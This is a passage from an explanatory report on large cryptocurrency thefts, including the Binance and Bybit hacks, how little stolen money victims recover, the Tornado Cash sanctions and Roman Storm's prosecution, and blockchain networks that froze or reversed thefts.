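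At the next hearing, on 1 December, the judge approved a six-week deadline, ending about mid-January 2027, for companies holding the money to hand it over. The judge also allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore. Basis Desk reports that returned assets must stay separate from Binance's other money while the court decides who owns them. Circle is subject to the Abu Dhabi order, and its frozen tokens are also part of the American forfeiture case, so the two courts will have to avoid both awarding the same money.

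The court cannot order a company to freeze the stolen bitcoin, because no company controls it. Instead, the court allowed Binance to notify the thief by sending messages to the addresses over the blockchain. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes this as a test of how the law works on assets that nobody can centrally freeze. The thief will ignore the messages, but a broker or exchange that later accepts the coins will find it harder to claim that it knew nothing about the theft.

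The first sizeable sum came back in early December, five weeks after the theft. Binance recovered $28 million with help from BitGo, a stablecoin issuer, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). The amount matches the 27.8 million USD1 that World Liberty Financial had frozen about two hours after the theft, so these are probably the same tokens.

The independent investigator SomaXBT had earlier estimated that $32 million was recovered. That figure referred to assets that Arbitrum's committee had moved out of the thief's control but that Binance had not received. They remained locked until the holders of Arbitrum's token voted on what to do with them.

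By Binance's figures, the $28 million is 0.4% of what it lost and 1% of what companies had frozen. About $2.8 billion was still awaiting court decisions. The remaining $3.5 billion had kept moving, except for the bitcoin, which didn't need to move to avoid being frozen.

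## Bybit and the share thieves kept in the largest cryptocurrency thefts

On 21 February 2025, twenty months before the Binance theft, the same North Korean group stole about $1.46 billion, almost all of it in ether, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. By August 2026 Bybit had recovered 3.3% of the money, and exchanges and other firms were holding another 2.1% frozen.

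### How the hackers took the ether

Bybit kept the ether in a cold wallet, which is normally offline. Several employees had to approve each transfer out of it, using software from an outside company, Safe. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, hackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and used that access to alter the page Bybit's employees saw. The page showed a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, but the instruction they signed sent the ether to the hackers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, count 401,347 ether among the stolen assets. Most of the rest was tokens that represent ether deposited with other services.

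The FBI blamed TraderTraitor five days after the theft, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, told customers the exchange could cover the whole loss.

### Traceable, dark and frozen coins

Over the next two months, Zhou published several counts of the stolen coins, divided into traceable coins, coins that had "gone dark" (investigators could no longer follow them), and frozen coins.

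| Date | Traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March 2025 | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 21 April 2025 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |
| 27 May 2025 | about 50% | about 46% | about 4% |

The dark share fell by more than half in March, even though the thieves were still laundering the money. Details of the first count, which ForkLog (2025) published, suggest a reason. About 79,700 ether had gone through eXch, an exchange that did not check its customers' identities. Another 23,600 had gone through a service of OKX, another exchange, whose information Bybit needed to follow them, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit CEO says $1 billion of stolen assets still trackable*. Together these coins made up 21% of the total, almost exactly the dark share in the first count.

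Investigators probably then got some of the missing information, or matched coins entering these services with coins of similar value leaving them. The amount they could not trace fell by about 62,000 ether, far more than they had lost track of at OKX, so they must also have traced some of the eXch coins.

The later rise in the dark total is more simply explained by further laundering. By 21 April the thieves had put 944 bitcoin, worth about $90 million, through Wasabi, a wallet program that arranges coinjoins. They had also used several mixers, and much of the mixed money had moved on to private brokers and person-to-person trading sites, according to a second article by ForkLog (2025). The dark total reached $644 million by late May, according to Poddar's *Bybit hack update* (2025), and later passed $868 million, or over 60% of the stolen assets, according to The Defiant's *Over 60% of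 Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack*.

The share of coins that investigators could no longer trace is therefore a poor measure of what the thieves had secured. On 20 March investigators could still follow 89% of the coins, but companies had frozen less than 4%. Most of the traceable coins were by then bitcoin, which Bybit could track but not stop from moving, and investigators lost track of many of them within weeks. Lost coins can also become traceable again, for instance if police seize a mixer's records.

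Tracing is useful when coins reach somebody who can lock them. The Wilson Center lists three such moments: when the thief swaps the coins for bitcoin, swaps them for a stablecoin, or cashes out at an exchange. The first was no help to Bybit because the thieves made the swap through THORChain. By late April they had converted about 84% of the stolen ether into bitcoin that way.

Some of the money later reached the Tron blockchain, where launderers changed it into the stablecoin USDT and sold it through suspected Chinese brokers, according to Hacken's *Inside the Hunt for the Bybit Billion*. Tether could have frozen those tokens if it had identified them in time.

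### What Bybit had recovered by August 2026

Bybit (2026) reported in August 2026 that $48.4 million had been recovered and about $30.5 million was frozen at more than 28 exchanges and custodians (institutions that hold assets for their owners). The total, $78.9 million, is 5.4% of what the thieves took.

A much earlier freeze probably accounts for most of the recovered money. By April 2025, Mantle, a blockchain network that runs on top of Ethereum, had helped block $42 million, over three quarters of everything frozen by then. Bybit offered the public rewards for information. It received 5,443 reports in 60 days, judged 70 credible, and paid $2.3 million to 12 contributors, including Mantle.

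The *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026), by the tracing firm Global Ledger, gives different figures, with $72.5 million of the Bybit money frozen and $38.4 million returned. Its frozen figure is $42 million higher than Bybit's. Mantle helped to block the same amount, so Global Ledger may have counted that money twice.

Accounts of the other 95% also differ. An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, says North Korea has converted all of the stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money, which can't be right if Bybit has recovered some of it. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory* says North Korea laundered most of it. The Defiant's *North Korean Hackers Have Laundered Over $1 Billion Stolen From Bybit* reports that over 80% had disappeared within six months.

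### The lawsuit against unknown holders

On 8 August 2026 Bybit announced that it had sued North Korea, its main foreign intelligence agency and the Lazarus Group, a common name for North Korea's hackers, in a federal court in Washington. It also sued whoever now holds or moves the stolen coins, listing them as "John Does", the name American courts use for people not yet identified. While the case continues, a preliminary injunction forbids them to transfer the coins Bybit has identified.

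American federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's assets just because the plaintiff is seeking damages. They can when the plaintiff claims particular property, and traceable stolen coins can qualify, according to a decision published by FindLaw. Orrick's *District Court prevents disposal of cryptocurrency linked to hack* (2021) describes a similar freeze that a New York court ordered that year after an attack on an exchange network. But in Counsel Stack's *JustM2J LLC v. Brewer* (2025), a California court refused an emergency freeze, though it let the plaintiff request some information early.

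If $2 million of Bybit's coins turn up in an account at an American exchange, Bybit can send the exchange the injunction, and the exchange will almost certainly lock the account. Bybit can then ask who opened it. The court allowed early requests for information because Bybit alleged that traceable coins had reached exchanges operating in the United States, according to Lowenstein Crypto (2026).

The injunction also covers identified coins in a private wallet, but it is much harder to enforce there. It can't cover the dark coins, because a court can only protect coins that Bybit has identified.

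Some exchanges freeze accounts without an order. In a Hong Kong case described by Davis Polk, Binance agreed to lock the suspected accounts for seven days as a courtesy. The court later lifted an injunction against Binance.

Bybit would probably collect nothing from a judgment against North Korea itself, and it would have to compete with people who already hold such judgments. In May 2026, people with $696 million in judgments against North Korea asked a New York court to keep $71 million of cryptocurrency frozen so they could collect from it, according to Law360's *Kim et al v. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025). The coins were stolen from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency investment service. Their claim treats stolen coins as North Korean property. If courts accept that, a robbed company could get its coins frozen and then lose them to North Korea's other victims.

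### Ten large thefts compared

The next table compares Bybit with nine other large thefts. "Frozen" means frozen but not yet returned at the latest count. The figures for Drift and KelpDAO come from TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) and are as of spring 2026. Most recovery figures for the older thefts are rounded from the robbed companies' announcements.

| Theft | Date | Value when stolen | Frozen | Recovered | Main reason |
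|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox | 2011–2014 | about $470m | none known | almost none from the thieves | Thieves took bitcoin for years before the exchange admitted the loss |
| Coincheck | January 2018 | about $530m | little | almost none | The stolen coin, NEM, had no issuer that could freeze it |
| KuCoin | September 2020 | about $280m | unclear | about 84% | Issuers blocked or replaced many of the stolen tokens |
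| Poly Network | August 2021 | about $610m | none | nearly all | The thief returned the money |
| Ronin | March 2022 | $615m | unclear | over $30m | Mostly ether; police seized a small part later |
| DMM Bitcoin | May 2024 | $308m | none reported | none reported | All in bitcoin |
| WazirX | July 2024 | about $235m | about $3m | none reported | Thieves swapped most of the tokens for ether |
| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.46bn | $30.5m | $48.4m | Almost all in ether |
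| Drift | April 2026 | $285m | none reported | none reported | Thieves swapped the tokens for ether within hours |
| KelpDAO | April 2026 | $292m | about $75m | disputed in court | Thieves left some ether on Arbitrum, whose committee could freeze it |

Victims of the ten thefts recovered about 18% of the money. Nearly all of that was recovered in the KuCoin and Poly Network thefts, and victims of the other eight recovered about 2%. So the claim that cryptocurrency thieves keep nearly everything is close to true for those eight, if "keep" only means that the victim did not get the money back.

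The KuCoin thieves are the clearest exception among those who tried to keep the money. They took many different tokens, and the companies that issued them could freeze the stolen tokens or replace the whole token with a new version. The Drift thieves faced a similar danger because they converted what they took into USDC, which Circle could freeze. They moved the USDC to Ethereum and swapped it for ether before Circle froze it.

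The thief who robbed Poly Network, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, voluntarily returned the money over about two weeks. Smaller victims have negotiated similar returns. Global Ledger reports that the trading platform GMX offered its thief a reward and got back about 90%. Loopscale, a lending service, got everything back after promising not to take legal action if the thief met a deadline. These deals appeal to thieves who fear arrest, so a thief working for the North Korean government, who is unlikely ever to face an American court, has little reason to accept one.

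### Where the figures fail

The value for Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that was once the world's largest, is a rough guess at best. It applies the bitcoin price of early 2014, when the exchange collapsed, to coins that thieves had been taking since 2011, when bitcoin was far cheaper. It also includes about 200,000 bitcoin that had not been stolen, which Mt. Gox found in an old wallet a few weeks after filing for bankruptcy.

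The usual figure for the theft from Ronin, a blockchain built for a video game, has a similar but smaller problem. Ronin's operators noticed the theft six days after it happened, and the $615 million figure uses the price of ether on the day they found out, which was higher than on the day of the theft.

The entries marked "none reported" are weaker evidence that nothing was recovered than a confirmed zero would be. A company has good reason to announce a recovery, but no one has to announce that there was none, and DMM Bitcoin has since closed. Customers' losses can also differ considerably from the figures in the table. Coincheck repaid its customers with its own money, so they recovered most of their losses even though the thieves kept the coins.

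### What the thieves could use

The thieves gain less than the victims lose, because brokers who buy the coins without asking questions demand a discount. RUSI's *Crypto crash threatens North Korea's stolen funds* (2022) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that North Korea gets only a third of the coins' value in some transactions. RUSI's Aaron Arnold compared selling the coins to selling a stolen Van Gogh. The brokers also often hold the cash outside North Korea.

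Another estimate of the share kept is much higher. A researcher quoted in CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion* offered an optimistic guess that the thieves had lost 15% to freezes, fees and brokers combined.

If brokers had paid a third of the market price for everything stolen from Bybit that was neither recovered nor frozen, North Korea would have received about $460 million. If its total loss had been 15%, it would have received about $1.24 billion. The real sum is probably between the two, since the lower estimate applies to only some deals. Even the lower figure is almost six times what the Bangladesh Bank thieves sent to Manila.

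Price changes can affect how much thieves keep as much as brokers do. Ether lost more than half its value in the three months after the Ronin theft. In April 2025 Zhou valued 10,003 of the bitcoin bought with Bybit's ether at about $960 million. At the 1 December 2026 price they would be worth about $610 million, although the thieves had probably sold many of them by then.

Thieves can also make a large profit by holding stolen coins if the price rises. When the Mt. Gox trustee began repaying creditors in bitcoin in 2024, he still had about 140,000 of the coins found in the old wallet. They were worth over $8 billion, many times the 2014 value of everything the exchange had reported missing. A thief who had kept as many coins for as long would have made the same gain.

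Some thieves wait before selling stolen coins. TRM Labs found that the ether from the Drift theft had not moved since the day the hackers took it, and expects them to spend months or years selling it. Thieves can't safely use such coins yet. The coins may rise in value, but police may also find the private key, as they did years after a theft from the exchange Bitfinex.

### How famous cases distort the picture

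Global Ledger's report covers 255 thefts from 2025, most of them little known, totaling $4.04 billion. At the time of its research, 48.8% of the money was unspent, 9.5% was frozen, and victims had recovered 6.5%. Most of the remaining 35% had presumably gone through exchanges, mixers and similar services. "Unspent" includes coins that moved and then stopped, so some may be held by a broker who has already paid the thief.

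The frozen figure overstates how much companies stopped. It includes $84 million that attackers took from Nobitex, an Iranian exchange, and deliberately sent to addresses that nobody can spend from. Without that money, the frozen share is 7.4%, and more than half of that comes from Cetus, a trading service covered in a later section.

Bybit got back 2.6% of its stolen money by Global Ledger's count, while the other 254 victims together got back 8.7% of theirs. Two thefts, from UPCX and Balancer, accounted for more than half of what those 254 recovered.

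The 18% recovery rate in the table of ten thefts is probably too high, because it includes KuCoin and Poly Network, which are famous partly because the money came back. The table is also biased in the other direction, because investigators have attributed at least six of the ten thefts to North Korea, whose hackers are unusually hard to arrest or bargain with.

Figures weighted by money have the same problem, because a few large thefts dominate them. Three thefts made up more than two thirds of the value stolen in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures cited in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025). In the first four months of 2026, the Drift and KelpDAO thefts made up 3% of the incidents TRM Labs counted and 76% of the value. An average weighted by money mostly reflects a few North Korean operations, and is a poor guide to how an ordinary thief fares with $500,000.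 None of these figures include thefts that victims never disclosed.

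## Sanctions against the mixer Tornado Cash

An exchange can lock stolen ether only if it recognises the coins, so thieves use mixers to disguise them. In August 2022 the US government sanctioned one of the most popular mixers, Tornado Cash. Nobody can switch off Tornado Cash's programs, which run on a blockchain, so the sanctions could only work by keeping people from using them.

### Why a small pool hides little

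A mixer pays coins out of a shared pool to new addresses, so observers can see every deposit and withdrawal but not which ones belong together. If someone deposits an unusual amount, such as 73.2 ether, and a new address receives the same amount the next day, observers can match the two. Tornado Cash therefore accepts only fixed amounts, which for ether are 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 per deposit.

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating Decentralized Systems* that if 1,000 people each deposit one ether, any given withdrawal has a one in 1,000 chance of being a particular person's. A thief with a large sum gets far less protection. Suppose a thief makes 50 deposits of 100 ether each, ten other people make one such deposit each, and all 60 deposits later come out at separate new addresses. Each address has a five in six chance of belonging to the thief. An exchange could refuse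 coins from all 60 and be wrong about only ten. To reduce that chance to one in ten, the thief would need 450 deposits from other people, totalling 45,000 ether.

### eXch and Cryptomixer

Some mixers are businesses. The customer sends coins to an operator, who later sends back different coins, minus a fee. The operator may keep records, and police can arrest the operator and seize the servers. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

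On 30 April 2025, German police seized the servers of eXch, the exchange that handled some of the ether stolen from Bybit. In late November 2025, Swiss and German police, with help from the European police agency Europol, shut down Cryptomixer, which pooled bitcoin and paid it out after random delays.

| | eXch | Cryptomixer |
|---|---|---|
| Operating since | 2014 | 2016 |
| Estimated total handled | $1.9bn | €1.3bn |
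| Coins seized | €34m | over €25m |
| Data seized | over 8 terabytes | over 12 terabytes |

In both cases the police seized coins worth only about 2% of what the service had handled, because a mixer soon pays out most of what it takes in. The eXch operators had also announced two weeks earlier that they would close on 1 May, so customers had time to withdraw. The data may be more useful than the coins if it links old deposits to withdrawals.

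### How Tornado Cash works without an operator

Police could not have found such records at Tornado Cash, because the mixer needs no record of which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) describe the steps in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*. The depositor's software picks a secret number and sends a scrambled version of it to the pool's smart contract along with the ether. For a withdrawal, the software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof and pays the ether to a new address.

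The new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it some from an old address would expose the owner. A third party called a relayer can pay the fee instead and keep part of the withdrawal, perhaps 0.02 ether out of 1.

The developers, including Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, put the first contracts on Ethereum in 2019 and could initially change the pools' code. They gave up that power in 2020 in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). Since then nobody, including the developers, has been able to alter or remove the pools. Most people used Tornado Cash through a website, but users with some technical skill can send instructions directly to the contracts.

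### The sanctions and the appeals court ruling

OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list on 8 August 2022, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2022) said in its announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash*, that North Korea's hackers had put over $455 million through the mixer from the Ronin theft, the largest cryptocurrency theft known at the time. That was about three quarters of the stolen money.

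The Treasury also said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. That figure is probably far too high and most likely includes everyone's deposits. *zkMixer* (2025), a proposal for a mixer with built-in checks against money laundering, puts the share of Tornado Cash deposits linked to crime at just over 25%. At that share, $7 billion in criminal deposits would mean total deposits of around $28 billion, yet all mixers together handled only $7.8 billion in 2022.

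Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. A federal judge in Texas ruled against them in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed his decision on 26 November 2024. Sanctions law allows the government to block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning something means being able to exclude others from it. Because nobody can keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools, the court concluded that they are not property. It added that the sanctions had not achieved their purpose, because the North Korean hackers were "not actually blocked from retrieving their assets".

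The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025. It kept Semenov on it, according to Blockhead's *Treasury Department Lifts Sanctions on Tornado Cash, Reaffirms Commitment to Cybersecurity* (2025). Five weeks later the Texas judge ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025).

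### The case against Roman Storm

The ruling protected the program but not its developers Storm and Semenov, whom US prosecutors had charged in August 2023. Storm asked the court to dismiss the charges after the ruling. According to CoinDesk (2025), Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused because Storm was accused of conspiring to violate the sanctions on the Lazarus Group, not those on Tornado Cash.

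In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Prosecutors want to retry him on both. The judge has moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, and in late August 2026 she had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

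The government alleges that the founders knew who was using their service and kept running it. They added a sanctions check to the website while hackers were sending the Ronin money through Tornado Cash, but knew that the check "would be easy to evade", according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023). They also continued to maintain the service after journalists asked them about the stolen money.

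Privacy advocates reply that most users had good reasons to hide their transactions. Anyone who learns who owns an address can see that person's past payments and balance. One of the six users who sued, Tyler Almeida, had donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the donation to him. Another, Kevin Vitale, started using Tornado Cash after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address.

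The DeFi Education Fund, a lobbying group, warned the court that Storm's conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code criminals later misuse, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that a prosecutor implied at a hearing in April 2026 that even users whose money mixed with criminals' money might be liable.

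The fund's warning is too broad if it covers people who only publish code, because the founders also maintained a website and knew that thieves were using the service. But the advocates are right that Storm could not have stopped the North Koreans. A better check on the website would have turned away careless criminals, but skilled hackers could have bypassed it by sending their instructions directly to the contracts.

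### What happened to deposits

Brownworth and colleagues, two of whom work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied the ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. The table compares weekly averages before and after the sanctions.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
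| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The sanctions almost certainly caused most of this drop. The price of TORN, a token that lets holders vote on some Tornado Cash features, peaked the day before the announcement and fell by 60% within days, so traders had not expected the announcement. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges began to block transactions involving Tornado Cash. Cristodaro and colleagues report that major wallet programs also removed the service or showed warnings.

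The study covered Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon up to June 2025 and found a larger drop, of over 90% within a month on all three. This probably overstates the drop on Ethereum. The study reports an average of more than 3,800 weekly deposits there before the sanctions, which would total about half a million by August 2022, but its own table lists only about 202,000 over the pools' whole life. The 3,800 may be a peak rather than an average, so the New York figures look more reliable.

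The two studies also disagree about how much ether stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues say the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months, and were still shrinking in 2025. Brownworth and colleagues found that people withdrew a great deal at first, but that by the end of 2023 balances had recovered in all but the 100-ether pool. The deposits and withdrawals in Cristodaro and colleagues' own table support Brownworth and colleagues' finding. Subtracting the withdrawals from the deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in June 2025, roughly a quarter below the old level.

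Many people therefore left their money in the pools or put more in, while far fewer moved any. Some of the remaining users deposited large sums. In the first eight weeks of the sanctions, 487 addresses deposited 47,057 ether, worth $62.6 million, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). That is an average of about 97 ether per address. Honest users had the most to lose by defying the sanctions, so the share of criminals among the remaining depositors may have risen.

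Cristodaro and colleagues saw no rebound in usage on any of the three blockchains after the sanctions were lifted in March 2025, although their summary mentions a limited recovery. Their data end only three months later, too soon to rule out a slower return.

### How far block producers complied

A Tornado Cash transaction takes effect only when someone puts it in a block. On Ethereum, specialised companies called builders usually assemble the blocks. Intermediaries called relays pass the blocks to a validator, which picks one to add to the chain. Any of them can refuse to handle Tornado Cash transactions.

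Many did refuse. Relays that promised to follow US sanctions at first supplied over 80% of the blocks produced this way, though all of them let some forbidden transactions through, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023). Transactions under sanctions waited only a few seconds longer than others, with a median of 14.93 seconds compared with 8.87, according to *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022).

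Compliance increased a year later. Brownworth and colleagues found that the builders of 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions when the Texas judge ruled for the Treasury in August 2023. Nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders still included went through one company, Titan Builder, which built 10.6% of blocks. Brownworth and colleagues call this reliance on one company a sign of fragility, since Titan could have stopped too.

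But Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a user who had to wait for one of Titan's blocks would have waited about two minutes on average. There is also no sign that users paid extra to have their transactions included, since blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees than other blocks. If Titan had stopped including these transactions, smaller builders or validators that build their own blocks could still have included them. Blocking the transactions permanently would require almost every block producer to refuse them.

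### Slower, and perhaps dearer

The sanctions did not stop thieves from using Tornado Cash, but they greatly reduced the number of other people's deposits thieves could hide among. A thief who wanted to mix 100,000 ether in deposits of 100, while making no more than a tenth of all deposits, would make 1,000 deposits and have to wait for other people to make 9,000. That would take under eight weeks at the average rate before the sanctions, and almost seven months at the rate afterwards. A real thief would have to wait longer in both cases, because these rates include deposits in the smaller pools, which don't help hide someone moving 100 ether at a time.

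A thief in a hurry can accept worse odds, but exchanges may still refuse the coins without proof of theft, because any coins from a mixer are suspect. The thief then has to accept the discount that brokers demand for stolen coins. It is unknown how much the sanctions added to that discount.

Thieves can also launder money in other ways, as those who robbed Bybit and Binance did with coinjoins. The criminal money passing through all mixers fell from $1.01 billion in 2022 to $504 million in 2023, according to *zkMixer*, but hackers also stole much less in 2023. Cristodaro and colleagues could not see where Tornado Cash's former users went, so part of the drop in Tornado Cash deposits may reflect money that thieves laundered in other ways.

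## Blockchains that blocked or reversed thefts by collective decision

Block producers who refused Tornado Cash transactions barely delayed them, because other producers still accepted them. On some blockchains, though, the people who run the network have agreed to block or reverse a theft and succeeded. A native coin's ledger is whatever record the computers on the network accept, so a transfer can be reversed if enough of their operators install software that undoes it.

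### Stopping a chain, ignoring an address and rewriting balances

Suppose a thief has sent 1,000 stolen coins to a new address. The validators can stop the whole chain by producing no more blocks. The thief then can't move the coins, but nobody else can make a payment either, so a halt can only be temporary.

The validators can also keep the chain running but refuse transactions from the thief's address. The number that must agree depends on the blockchain. On Sui, a transaction needs approval from validators with more than two thirds of the stake, the coins that validators and their backers lock up as a deposit, so validators with just over a third can block it. On Ethereum, the refusal works only if a majority of validators also rejects every block that contains the thief's transaction.

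If the operators only ignore the thief's address, the coins stay there. To return them, the operators have to install software that rewrites balances, moving the 1,000 coins to the victim without the thief's signature. This leaves everyone else's payments in place, whereas a rollback discards every block since the theft and cancels all the payments in them.

### Ethereum after The DAO theft

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. It raised 12.7 million ether, 14% of all the ether in existence, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. On 17 June 2016 a thief took 3.6 million of it, worth about $60 million. The contract sent an investor's ether before lowering the investor's balance, so the thief's program could request the same money repeatedly before the first withdrawal was complete. The stolen ether went into an offshoot of the fund, and The DAO's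 rules prevented the thief from withdrawing it for several weeks.

Developers first proposed that miners, whose computers then did the work that validators do now, ignore withdrawals from The DAO. Szilágyi (2016) explained in *DAO Wars* that miners could vote on the plan by changing a limit on the size of their blocks. If the limit was low enough about six days later, miners with the new software would reject any transaction that released The DAO's money. Researchers at Cornell University then found that anyone could swamp the miners with transactions that took a lot of computing before they turned out to be forbidden, and the miners would earn no fees for the work. The developers dropped the plan.

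They turned to rewriting balances. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) says that at block 1,920,000 the new software would move all the ether held by The DAO and its offshoots to a contract where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. A poll weighted by ether holdings decided whether the most popular Ethereum program would make this change by default. *Ethereum Block 1,920,000* reports that more than 85% of the votes were in favour, although the holders of most ether did not vote. Each operator could still choose which version to run.

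The change took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners had adopted it and that investors had already recovered about 4.5 million ether. The change moved about 12 million ether in all, more than three times what the thief had taken, partly because it included money that friendly hackers had taken out of The DAO for safekeeping. The network discarded no blocks, and ordinary payments from those 33 days remained valid, although Fortune (2016) called the change a "full rollback".

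Some miners refused to switch and continued the old blockchain, now called Ethereum Classic. Its declaration promises a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". The thief kept the 3.6 million coins on that chain, though each was worth only a fraction of an ether. According to Buterin's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), the Ethereum Foundation put its resources into the new chain but said it did not oppose others.

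### The BNB Chain halt

On 6 October 2022 a thief used a forged message to make a bridge on BNB Chain, a blockchain closely tied to Binance, pay out 2 million of the chain's native coins (BNB), worth about $570 million. The chain's operators contacted its 26 active validators one by one and asked them to stop. The chain's rules limit how often each validator can produce blocks, so it cannot continue once about half the validators are offline.

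The validators halted the chain within a few hours of the first payout and restarted it the next morning with software that ignored the thief's addresses. The thief had moved $100 million to $110 million to other blockchains before the halt, but about 80% of the stolen value was stuck on BNB Chain. Critics took the halt as evidence that the chain was decentralised in name only. The operators said they had been delayed because they had to reach so many validators in different time zones.

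### The freeze and vote on Sui

On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui blockchain. The thief moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators began ignoring transactions from the thief's addresses, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The thief could no longer move the other $162 million, 73% of the total.

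Validators could ignore the thief without a formal vote, but returning the money required a change to Sui's software. The vote on that change began on 27 May, under rules set out in Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident*. Votes were weighted by stake. Validators with more than half of the total stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outweigh the no votes. People who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another one. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The vote ended a week after the theft, after running for two days instead of seven.

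The new software let a designated address act as each of the thief's two addresses for one published transaction. The money went to a wallet with six keys, four of which were needed for any payment. Cetus, the foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec held two keys each. Cetus planned to cover the missing $61 million with its reserves and a loan from the foundation.

The foundation excluded its own stake from the vote to stay neutral, but its neutrality was limited because it organised the vote, lent to the victim and held two of the keys. In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compares the decision to the one that split Ethereum in 2016. Sui did not split, but critics objected that validators could ignore any other user in the same way they had ignored the thief.

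### The Arbitrum Security Council

Arbitrum runs on top of Ethereum, and holders of its ARB token vote on how to run it. In an emergency, nine of the 12 members of its Security Council can change its core programs without waiting for a vote.

The council can use this power to move coins without their owner's private key. Arbitrum accepts some instructions through a contract on Ethereum called the Inbox. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) says the council replaced the Inbox with a version that could send instructions in another address's name. The council used this version to order a transfer out of the thief's address and then restored the original, all in one step. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) says the forced transfer also invalidates transactions that the thief signed in advance for the same place in the queue.

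The council first did this after the KelpDAO theft of 18 April 2026, when it moved 30,766 ether worth about $71 million. The Block reported the freeze in *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026), just after midnight Eastern time on 21 April, more than two days after the theft. The council had time to act because the thieves left the ether idle, according to ZippFeed's *Arbitrum Security Council reveals why it froze $72M*, a summary of an interview with council member Griff Green.

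In October the council acted much faster, moving 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB out of the Binance thief's address about four hours after the first withdrawals. These coins made up only 0.5% of the total stolen. ARB tokens also carry votes, and those the council moved equaled about half the minimum turnout for a major decision, so moving them kept the thief from gaining a say in how Arbitrum is run.

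The council froze the coins in four hours, but returning them to Binance will take more than seven weeks, even if ARB holders approve it. Binance asked the holders to release the coins on 5 November and estimated that the process would take about 49 days, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). Three Binance companies offered to cover, without limit, any legal costs and losses of the council members and Arbitrum's developers. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by 2 December holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour, just over the required 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days.

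### Why Ethereum did not reverse the Bybit theft

After the Bybit theft in February 2025, Arthur Hayes, co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, publicly asked Buterin to support rolling back Ethereum. Developers rejected the idea. Tim Beiko, who coordinates work on Ethereum's core software, pointed out that The DAO's ether had been stuck in one place, while Bybit's could move immediately.

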